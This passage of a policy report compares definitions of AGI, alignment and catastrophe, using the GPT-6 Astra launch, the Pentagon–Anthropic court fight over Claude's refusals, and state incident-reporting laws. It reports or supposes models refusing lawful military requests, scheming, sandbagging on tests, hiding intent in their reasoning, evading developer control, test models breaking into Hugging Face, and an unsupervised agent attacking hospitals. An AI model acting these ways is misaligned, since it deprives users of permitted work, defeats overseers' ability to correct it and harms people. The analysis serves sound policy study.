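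The institute's question is harder to satisfy in several ways. An expert who thinks AI will match ordinary professionals in 2032 may expect it to take longer to beat the best tenth of them in every office occupation, longer still for the price to fall, and a few more years for half of an expert panel to acknowledge that this has happened. Only the IST phrase "all domains" might be more demanding, if a respondent took it to include skilled physical work. A footnote in the institute's post gives a shorter definition, under which a commercial system must beat "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher bar than the 90th percentile, so a reader who relied on the footnote would misunderstand which milestone the forecasters were dating.

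The two surveys also reached different people. Putting the institute's question to IST's respondents would separate the effect of the wording from that of the sample. If their median answer were the year X, the wording would explain the gap between X and IST's median of 2032, and the sample would explain the gap between X and the institute's median of 2050. Nobody has done this, though it should be possible, since two of the four people who wrote the IST report work at the institute.

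Other surveys give some idea of what X might be. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the same kind of researcher gave dates 69 years apart in response to two wordings with nearly the same meaning. The choice of respondents mattered much less in the institute's panel, where experts and superforecasters who answered an identical question differed by three years. But one organization recruited both groups, and neither resembles a group of defense and diplomatic staff. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by 80,000 Hours, reports a larger gap. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2048, a much later forecast than that of Metaculus, a public forecasting site that used the same definition. They answered before ChatGPT led many people to bring their forecasts forward, so some of the gap comes from timing. 80,000 Hours also suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested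 in AI, which is also true of IST's respondents.

The difference probably comes more from how the questions were worded than from who was asked, because changes in wording have moved forecasts by decades when the sample stayed the same. It therefore doesn't show that officials expect rapid progress while AI experts don't.

### GPT-6 Astra as a test case

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which can operate a computer much as a person does, to a limited set of organizations on September 3, 2026. Brockman closed his briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He was more guarded in the rest of the briefing. Forlini reports him saying that AGI had come in bits and pieces and that it would be reasonable to call Astra the first. According to The Next Web (2026), he left readers to decide whether the model qualifies, then added,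 "I think we're there."

OpenAI has not shown that Astra meets its charter's definition of AGI. Astra launched with high scores in software, mathematics, science and security, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not publish its score on GDPval, the company's own benchmark of economically valuable work. The missing score doesn't show that Astra would do badly, but it does mean that OpenAI claimed AGI without the evidence most relevant to its own definition. If physical work counts as economically valuable, the claim is harder to defend, because Astra works through a computer.

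OpenAI has also defined AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". In comments to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans this meant, at what tasks and with what tools. She also rejects the charter's test, because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, institutions and what a society chooses to reward. In her view Astra hasn't reached AGI on the public evidence because no definition is stable enough to judge it by, an objection that would apply to any model.

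ARC Prize has the most detailed evidence. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts a player into unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's Standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test), which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% on a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories, and there it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels.

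OpenAI's launch page quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who described this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". But ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes its co-founder Mike Knoop, who wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The two statements are compatible. ARC Prize had said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games are small and have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of the world. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the benchmark on the Standard harness, where Astra fell well short.

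That last requirement is open to challenge. Human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so a harness that lets the model keep its reasoning may be the fairer comparison. But a high score might also depend heavily on the software around a model. TechRepublic reports that Nvidia reached 100% by adding elaborate memory and tools to Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model that scores about 30% without them. A definition of AGI also has to settle whether "the system" includes its tools and which humans to compare it with. People can solve every game, but the average human tester scored 48%, according to TechRepublic, which puts Astra above the average tester on either harness.

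Astra almost certainly fails the IST wording. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. One such failure would disprove a claim about "all domains". It would hardly matter under the charter, because few employers pay for what an eight-year-old can do. OpenAI also hasn't shown that Astra can finish expert projects lasting months, which METR's definition requires, or that it beats the top tenth of professionals in every office occupation, which the Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires.

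Astra has its best chance of counting as AGI under DeepMind's ladder. Forrester, a consulting firm, takes the position in the title of its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, and "Competent" is also the name of the ladder's second level. The piece describes an argument that followed the launch. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips on which most AI models run, posted that "AGI has arrived". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester faults Huang because he never defined the term, and Marcus because he helped to write one definition and then argued from a different list of ten requirements, several of them closer to superintelligence.

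Aguilera Briones found the same pattern in older systems when he examined the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many tasks. He checked the claim against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only definitions based on performance on a chosen set of tasks supported it. He could not settle the claim under the economic definitions without evidence of AI replacing workers. He did all the scoring himself and says that others need to repeat it. Astra has since improved on the learning tests, but the economic evidence is still missing.

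If Brockman and Walsh stopped using the word "AGI", they might agree that Astra is excellent at many computer tasks and fails at some easy ones. They would probably still disagree about how much paid work it could do without supervision, a factual question on which trials in real workplaces could narrow their differences. Walsh also suspects that financial interest plays a part, since he thinks OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

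### What officials attach to the words

In written comments on the IST survey, several officials objected to AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a basis for policy. One didn't think they were "useful constructs to inform policy". Another argued that the government could improve its capabilities without any view on whether AGI is likely. Several blamed the companies, which in one respondent's words "manipulate the definitions of AGI and ASI to create hype for investment". Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call these respondents a vocal minority. Other respondents built their answers around these ideas, and one complained that the national security establishment "does not yet feel the AGI".

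Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also considers the term AGI useless. On a podcast before Astra's launch, he called it a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age. He said that people at OpenAI talk more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence", on which no single point matters much. Altman thinks the technology will soon go beyond what "AGI" describes, whereas skeptical officials doubt it will get that far, so they disagree sharply about what a ministry should prepare for.

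In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, with AGI as part of its brief. In public remarks, members of Congress often treat AGI as the finish line of a race with China and focus mainly on who gets there first. Safety researchers who expect AGI to be hard to control care less about which country builds it than about whether anyone can correct it.

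By September 2026 the White House had switched to the term "super intelligence". President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A company could adopt all three even if none of its models is superintelligent by any definition, so the accord's name does little to identify which models it concerns.

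The same term appeared in diplomacy a few days earlier. After Trump met Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The US government said both sides had agreed to its term, while Beijing said it valued Washington's use of it. This may be only diplomatic courtesy. But an official in Beijing or Washington who learns of a dangerous failure in an ordinary AI model will have to decide whether it belongs in the talks, and it might seem to fit an "AI Dialogue" but not a "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

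### Who can declare that AGI has arrived

Aguilera Briones argues that setting the working definition of AGI is a form of power, because it determines when someone can announce that AGI has arrived. Such an announcement can move a company's valuation, start or delay regulation, and change what governments buy. For any definition, he therefore asks who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, who can check or appeal it, and who may revise the test. He thinks a definition is less fit to serve as a public standard if its author profits from it, though that doesn't make it wrong.

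Under a clause in the agreements between OpenAI and Microsoft, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, so OpenAI stood to gain from an early arrival and Microsoft from a late one. According to Willison's history of the clause, OpenAI licensed some of its "pre-AGI technologies" when the partnership began in 2019. Its published definition of AGI at the time was the one in its charter, which is too loose to settle a contract dispute. A 2023 agreement, according to documents reported by The Information, tied AGI to systems able to generate the maximum profit owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. Applying that test would still require a forecast of what a system could earn, and the forecaster might have a stake in the result.

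In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. In April 2026 the companies revised the deal again. Microsoft's license now runs through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. Brockman appeared to confirm this in September, when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report that Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

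So the argument holds, but less firmly than Aguilera Briones claims. The definition of AGI mattered while the contract depended on it, so Microsoft had good reason to bargain over it, and OpenAI did not keep sole control of the decision on whether AGI had been reached. Four months after the contract stopped depending on the term, OpenAI's president, Brockman, could use it freely. Under the 2025 terms, the same remark would have raised the question of whether OpenAI was about to call in the panel. An informal announcement may still influence investors, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when Brockman made his.

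Unlike the two companies, governments need a definition that gives early warning. Aguilera Briones judges definitions by whether they can settle a dispute, but he grants that someone who wants a warning should choose differently, because a test that triggers protective action early has to tolerate false alarms. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is the most exact of those compared here, but it would make a poor alarm because it counts only commercially available systems. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing, so they could not have met it, whatever they were able to do.

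## What each group means by alignment

Calling an AI system aligned means that it fits some standard, but people who use the word often don't say which one. In their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI researchers wrote that models producing untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text were "not aligned with their users". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute sees alignment as a problem that researchers must solve before anyone can safely continue developing AI. US and UK officials have recently addressed much of the same subject under other names, such as bias, security and "any lawful use".

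### Three senses of the word

*Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a paper for a leading machine-learning conference, treats alignment as a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the word should be able to say what has to match what. The paper describes three common pairs. Its evidence is what researchers write in papers, so it shows which senses of the word are in use but not how many people use each one.

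One sense of alignment is called task reliability. A model is aligned in this sense when its behavior on particular tasks matches what its developers intend, and misaligned to the extent that it falls short of the most competent answer. People who train models to follow instructions, describe images accurately or make fewer things up are working on this kind of alignment. This usage is common in academic machine learning and in AI companies' product work.

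Another sense is social judiciousness. In this sense, AI is aligned when the system as people use it, together with the institutions around it, meets some outside standard of what is good for society. AI ethics researchers usually have this sense in mind, though many don't call it alignment. A recommendation system that maximizes clicks, as its owner wished, while making its users addicted or more polarized does its task reliably but fails the social standard. The harm may come from biased training data or from powerful people using AI for their own ends. This sense of misalignment therefore includes misuse, which many safety researchers treat as separate from misalignment.

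The remaining sense is takeover avoidance, which most concerns the safety researchers who expect AI far more capable than today's. Such a system counts as aligned if the goal it is really working towards would not lead it to take power from people. These researchers fear a system that behaves well until people can no longer interfere. According to Jha and colleagues, the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 in work on this danger, rather than as an ordinary engineering term, and other academics and companies picked it up later.

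People also disagree about when to apply the test. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, distinguishes between defining misalignment as departure from a stated target and defining it as a harmful result. OpenAI and METR use the stated target, so unauthorized or deceptive behavior counts even if it hurts nobody. If misalignment is judged by results, someone can claim after almost any harm that it was unintended, because nobody can observe an intention. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. It would have been aligned by the standards of the time, but if transformers later did severe harm, a test based on results would make it misaligned in retrospect. He recommends fixing the target in advance, much as courts judge negligence by what someone could have known at the time. A trigger for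 reporting misalignment would also need a target fixed in advance, because a company can't report misalignment that depends on later events.

### How work on one sense can hurt another

Jha and colleagues go further and claim that the three senses compete. AI can cause harm by doing a task badly or by pursuing the wrong task very well, and fixing the first problem can make the second worse.

Their main example is hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods as fact. Someone worried about misinformation wants less of it. But a model that makes fewer mistakes is more capable, and it may also understand its own situation better. That understanding may make it better at noticing tests, underperforming on purpose or scheming against its overseers. A researcher who fears an AI takeover may therefore object to reducing hallucinations unless developers also add safeguards against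 those abilities.

Developers can also make a model better at a task while making it worse at avoiding harm. They can check whether a model solves mathematics problems, but they can't list everything it shouldn't do. Jha and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which were strong at mathematics, made up more answers on a test of facts about people than its GPT-4.5 did. Similarly, training a model so that its written reasoning never looks objectionable may teach it to hide its intent.

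Jha and colleagues answer the objection that these disagreements are only about values, or that a single broad ideal covers all three senses of alignment. They reply that no single ideal can include aims that set one another back. But good hospital care includes both discharging patients promptly and not sending them home ill, and those aims can conflict. Their better reply is that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who give it low priority must think it implausible, which is a difference of belief.

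A more modest objection is that the aims sometimes conflict but most work serves all of them. Jha and colleagues grant that filtering harmful material out of training data might help with both social harm and takeover without making a model much less useful, and that outside evaluations could help with both too. But they reply that "evaluation" is ambiguous, so a regulator worried about discrimination could end up paying for a test of whether a model can copy itself onto other machines. That example shows confusion more than conflict, because a regulator could test for both problems without hurting either cause.

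The last objection is that the paper has no data on research trends and no surveys or interviews. Jha and colleagues answer that researchers have to separate the concepts before they can count anything. They cite a 2025 study by Roytburg and Miller, which found that people who write about AI safety and those who write about AI ethics mostly cite their own side, but they note that citations can't show whether the two sides' aims conflict. They also leave open how much reducing hallucination adds to the abilities a scheming model would need, so their best-known example is still a hypothesis. A company could test it by training two copies of a model, only one of them to hallucinate less, and comparing how often each recognizes that it is being evaluated. If the difference were negligible, the modest objection would look much stronger.

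The confusion can do harm even if real conflicts are rare. A minister who hears that a new model is "better aligned" might conclude that humans are less likely to lose control of it, when the company has only measured how often the model makes things up.

Alignment also differs from safety, security and control, terms that people often use alongside it. Safety, as the self-driving car example showed, is about harm, whatever the designers intended. Security, as Khlaaf uses the word, is about protecting a system from attackers, so a thief could still steal a perfectly aligned model. Control is about whether people can direct, correct or stop a system, so they may keep control of a misaligned model if they can catch and block what it tries to do.

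### What officials say instead

The EU's AI Act uses the word "alignment" in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its binding articles. The recital lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the dangers from the most capable general-purpose models. The phrase seems to cover both task reliability ("human intent") and takeover ("issues of control"), and it doesn't specify whether the intent is the developer's, the user's or the public's. Jha and colleagues object that the Act's discussion of auditing doesn't separate the different senses of alignment, which leaves officials without a principled way to choose between auditing a model for demographic bias and auditing it for the ability to copy itself.

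In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which allows US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This requirement is a form of social judiciousness with a conservative standard. Jha and colleagues list complaints about "woke" chatbots alongside research on racial bias, since in both cases people judge a deployed system by an outside view of what is good for society. An official enforcing the order and a professor studying racial bias might agree on what a model does and still want opposite changes to it, which in this report's terms is a difference of interest.

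The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to people losing control of AI. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office. It remained interested in AI takeover, and in July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on the subject. The government had therefore mainly removed social harm from its remit. By "security" the institute means protecting the public from people who misuse AI, whereas Khlaaf means protecting the AI system.

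The US AI Safety Institute had covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the announcement did not list individual rights among its tasks. The center still tests models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and it became the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing. Its new tasks include assessing foreign AI systems and opposing foreign rules that the administration considers burdensome for US companies.

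The new names would probably change little in an emergency over a pathogen or a cyberattack, since both bodies still work on those dangers. But a researcher with evidence that a widely used model was giving some groups of patients worse medical advice could no longer assume that either body would consider the problem part of its job.

### When a model refuses

On April 16, 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI with company executives and academics. John McGuire, a Republican from Virginia, worried that AI systems could stop US forces from taking lethal action because of a model's conclusion about "moral" behavior, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a report republished by Rep. Dave Min's office. This is mostly the reporter's paraphrase of one member's view. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, also raised concerns about the administration's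 use of AI in the war with Iran.

Suppose an officer planning a lawful strike gives a model intercepted calls and asks which building to hit, and the model declines and explains why. Whether the model is aligned depends on which standard of alignment is used.

| Standard | Verdict on the refusal |
|---|---|
| Task reliability, with the user's intentions as the target | Misaligned, because the officer wanted an answer |
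| Task reliability, with the developer's intentions as the target | Aligned, if the company trained the model to refuse such requests |
| Social judiciousness | Depends on whether the strike, or the failure to strike, does more harm |
| Takeover avoidance | Little concern if the refusal is open, but serious concern if the model pretends to help and gives a false answer |

The first two rows come from a single sense of alignment, task reliability. Jha and colleagues describe it both as doing what developers intend and as doing what users want. For most customers the two are close enough. They differ when a company sells a model to an army, and McGuire can then worry about the model's task reliability while its developer is satisfied with it.

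In an ordinary case from 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's model, and it refused some of the agency's prompts. These refusals made sense for the general public but were a fault when the user was a public health agency. Once Anthropic knew, it worked with the government and outside partners on technical changes to make the model suit the agency's mission. Nothing in the later court record suggests that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or careless.

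### The Pentagon and Anthropic

By the time McGuire spoke, the Pentagon and Anthropic were in court over limits on Claude's use. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on August 27 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, lays out the undisputed facts. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

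Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance. On autonomous warfare, he thought Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, his main concern was harm to society, because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws did not anticipate. He wrote that the limits were based on knowledge of how the models behave and were not meant to second-guess the military's expertise, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so its objection was not only technical.

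The Pentagon also wanted reliability, but by this it meant that AI should reliably carry out the military's intentions. Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February that its concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" his department. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a milder version of the argument for the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, stressing the operational uncertainty when the supplier of a critical AI system keeps control over lawful military uses of it. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece sympathetic to the Pentagon, adds that the appeals record describes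 Claude refusing some requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material.

On February 27 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts under two laws.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. She also found that the law in her case concerned sabotage by an adversary, and she saw no evidence of that. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has it, and cannot see the military's prompts. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

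On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the Pentagon under a broader law that requires no bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from doing work the department considered authorized, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He and Judge Neomi Rao had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the question was its conduct, not its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

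The two rulings differ partly in what each judge took the restrictions to be. Lin described separate layers in the commercial version of Claude, including alignment training, which shapes what the model will do, and a usage policy, which users agree to follow. The two disputed limits were in the policy, so they bound the Pentagon only by contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Katsas relied on the company's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude", which concerns the model itself. Both kinds of restriction limit use, but only restrictions in the model can cause the problem that worried McGuire, a soldier whose software won't answer.

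Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief for Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case*. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former senior officials, from Republican and Democratic administrations, urged the appeals court to reconsider. They argued that companies will stop building in safeguards if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can get them blacklisted. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration asked the full court in November to leave the ruling in place.

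Applying Chalmers's method to the word "reliable" shows how much of this dispute was about facts. Two of the questions were factual: whether Anthropic could switch Claude off during a battle, and whether Claude is ready to choose and attack targets on its own. Lin found the evidence on the first one-sided, and Hegseth said nothing at the February meeting that contradicted Amodei on the second. The remaining disagreement, over whether a supplier may rule out a use that the law allows, is a difference of interests that agreeing on definitions would not have settled.

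One episode looks like a failure to ask what someone meant. An Anthropic executive made a remark to a software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation, and Michael cited it as a sign of hostility. The administrative record doesn't show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task, thought the use was immoral or illegal, or meant something else. Before Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

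## How large a harm counts as catastrophic, and how much risk is acceptable

Under California law, an AI incident that kills more than 50 people can count as a catastrophe. OpenAI's safety framework sets the threshold for "severe harm" at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, and IST asked its national security respondents about a catastrophe with more than 10 million deaths. Senator Ted Cruz has used the word for the United States losing the AI race to China, which need not kill anyone. Two people who agree that AI could cause a catastrophe may therefore be thinking of events whose death tolls differ by a factor of 200,000, or of different kinds of event.

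### The thresholds

*California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk", and all developers of frontier models to report certain accidents. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

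New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also called SB 315, use almost the same words. Both will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. New York's act adds that a fall in the value of shares is not property damage. Without that rule, a minor accident could legally count as a catastrophe if news of it cut a company's market value by $1 billion.

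The figure of 50 seems to have been negotiated. An earlier draft of SB 53, which a California Assembly committee analysed, set the threshold at more than 100 people. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's governor signed in December 2025 also used 100, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Lawmakers lowered it to 50 when they amended the act to match California's.

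The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models with "systemic risk", which it defines by the reach of the harm rather than by a number of deaths. The Act sets a very low bar for a "serious incident". The death of one person or serious harm to one person's health is enough, according to the definition quoted in the European Commission's draft guidelines (2025). Serious damage to property or the environment also counts, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how companies should report such incidents. The code is voluntary, but CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls its chapter on safety and security the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

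The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI explains there that it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address lesser harms. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. On the same day, it published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets the California and EU rules. Its definition of systemic risk borrows wording from the state laws, including "foreseeable and material" and "development, storage, use, or deployment". OpenAI staff therefore work with one definition for the company's own decisions and another for regulators.

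Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, also gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and version 3 took effect in February 2026, so the 2023 figures are not a guide to the company's current commitments.

| Text and term | People | Money | Cause | One incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
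| California, New York and Illinois laws, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Or more than $1 billion in property damage | Help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or evading control | Yes |
| EU, "serious incident" | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | Serious property damage, with no figure | Any incident or malfunction that leads to the harm, even indirectly | Yes |
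| EU, "systemic risk" | No figure | No figure | Abilities of the most capable models | No |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | No limit in the definition | Not stated |
| IST survey, "catastrophe" | More than 10 million killed before 2050 | None | AI | Not stated |

OpenAI uses its definition in advance, to choose which abilities it should guard against most heavily, whereas a state mostly needs to know what has just happened. A higher threshold is therefore not necessarily a sign of laxity. The two uses can still conflict. After an accident that killed 60 people, a company's safety lead might sincerely tell colleagues that it was not a catastrophe while the company's lawyers were reporting it as one.

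### Sixty deaths and $400 million

Suppose that in March 2027, when all three state laws are in effect, a large developer's model is working as an agent for a software firm. With nobody supervising it, the agent breaks into the computers of a hospital group with sites in Chicago and Dublin and locks the staff out. Sixty patients die, and property damage comes to $400 million. The developer has signed the EU code.

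The incident meets the state definition because its 60 deaths exceed the threshold of 50, even though the damage falls well short of the alternative threshold of $1 billion. A cyberattack with no human oversight is a listed cause, and one attack counts as a single incident. The developer must therefore notify several offices, on different timetables.

- The EU's AI Office must hear within two days if the attack caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Otherwise the deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.
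- An office in New York's Department of Financial Services must hear within 72 hours of the developer having good reason to believe that a reportable incident has occurred.
- The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the state's attorney general, must also hear within 72 hours.
- California's Office of Emergency Services must hear within 15 days of the discovery.

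If the attack is ongoing and lives are in immediate danger, all three states require the developer to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Under the EU code, the developer then sends updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The state reporting clauses name public agencies and do not mention the hospitals. If the same attack had happened in October 2026, the developer would have owed reports only to California and the EU.

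A large developer that failed to report in New York or Illinois would face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A developer counts as large only if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, so the first penalty would be less than 0.2% of revenue, and the developer would probably worry more about the damage to its reputation.

If the developer were OpenAI, none of this would meet its definition of severe harm, and meeting that definition would not trigger a report to anyone outside the company. It would take more than 166,000 such attacks to cause the number of deaths in IST's question.

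Under the state laws, whether a harm counts as catastrophic depends on its cause as well as its size. The same 60 deaths and $400 million in losses could qualify with one cause and not with another.

| What happened | State "catastrophic risk" | EU "serious incident" |
|---|---|---|
| The model attacked the hospitals with nobody supervising | Yes | Yes |
| A hacker directed the model's attack at every step | Probably not, because a person was in charge | Yes |
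| The model gave a poisoner expert help with a chemical weapon | Yes, unless similar information was public elsewhere | Yes |
| The model gave dangerous medical advice to 60 patients in different cities | No, because there was no single incident and no listed cause | Yes |

The second row is relevant to adversarial misuse, the threat that IST's respondents ranked highest. An attack in which a foreign hacker directs a model as a tool seems to fall outside the state definition, however many people die, because the laws treat a cyberattack as an AI catastrophe only when the AI carries it out largely on its own. One argument for this limit is that police and cybersecurity agencies already deal with human hackers. Officials would therefore be wrong to assume that developers will report every mass-casualty attack involving AI.

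People are also least likely to know the cause on the first night. Hospital staff can count the dead, but they may need the developer's logs to tell whether a person was steering the agent. New York and Illinois deal with this by starting the reporting deadline when the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, and the EU code accepts a reasonable suspicion that the model led to a death. The states also require developers to report some incidents with far fewer victims, including a loss of control that injures one person, so a careful company would probably report the hospital attack before the death toll passed 50.

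### Losing the race as the catastrophe

Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that losing the AI race to China would be "catastrophic", according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. He expected the winner to dominate the coming decades "both economically and militarily". He was speaking in an interview after a committee hearing on May 8, 2025, where Sam Altman of OpenAI told him that the United States was still ahead of China in AI, though not by much.

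Cruz concluded that the government should regulate AI lightly, as it had the internet in the 1990s. He promised a bill to create a "regulatory sandbox", which would shield AI development from heavy rules, and was pleased that all four witnesses had agreed that European-style regulation would be disastrous. All four ran or helped run companies that such rules would affect, so their agreement isn't independent evidence for his view.

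A year later, Mary Edly-Allen, the state senator who sponsored the Illinois law, spoke of "a responsibility to confront the catastrophic risks associated with the systems" in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats. Her bill required developers to report incidents and pay for outside audits. Cruz and Edly-Allen both argue that a catastrophe is possible and that the government should make it less likely, but they support opposite policies because they have different catastrophes in mind.

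In an invented example, a proposed safety rule would delay American models by six months. Everyone agrees that it would cut the chance of an AI accident with mass casualties from 3% to 2% and raise the chance of China taking the lead from 20% to 25%. The rule makes catastrophe one-third less likely for someone who defines it as the accident, but one-quarter more likely for someone who defines it as losing the lead. Someone who worries about both has to decide how they compare, which most arguments about "preventing catastrophe" never do. Here, the rule is worth having only if the accident would be more than five times as bad as losing the lead, because it lowers the chance of the accident by one percentage point and raises the chance of losing the lead by five.

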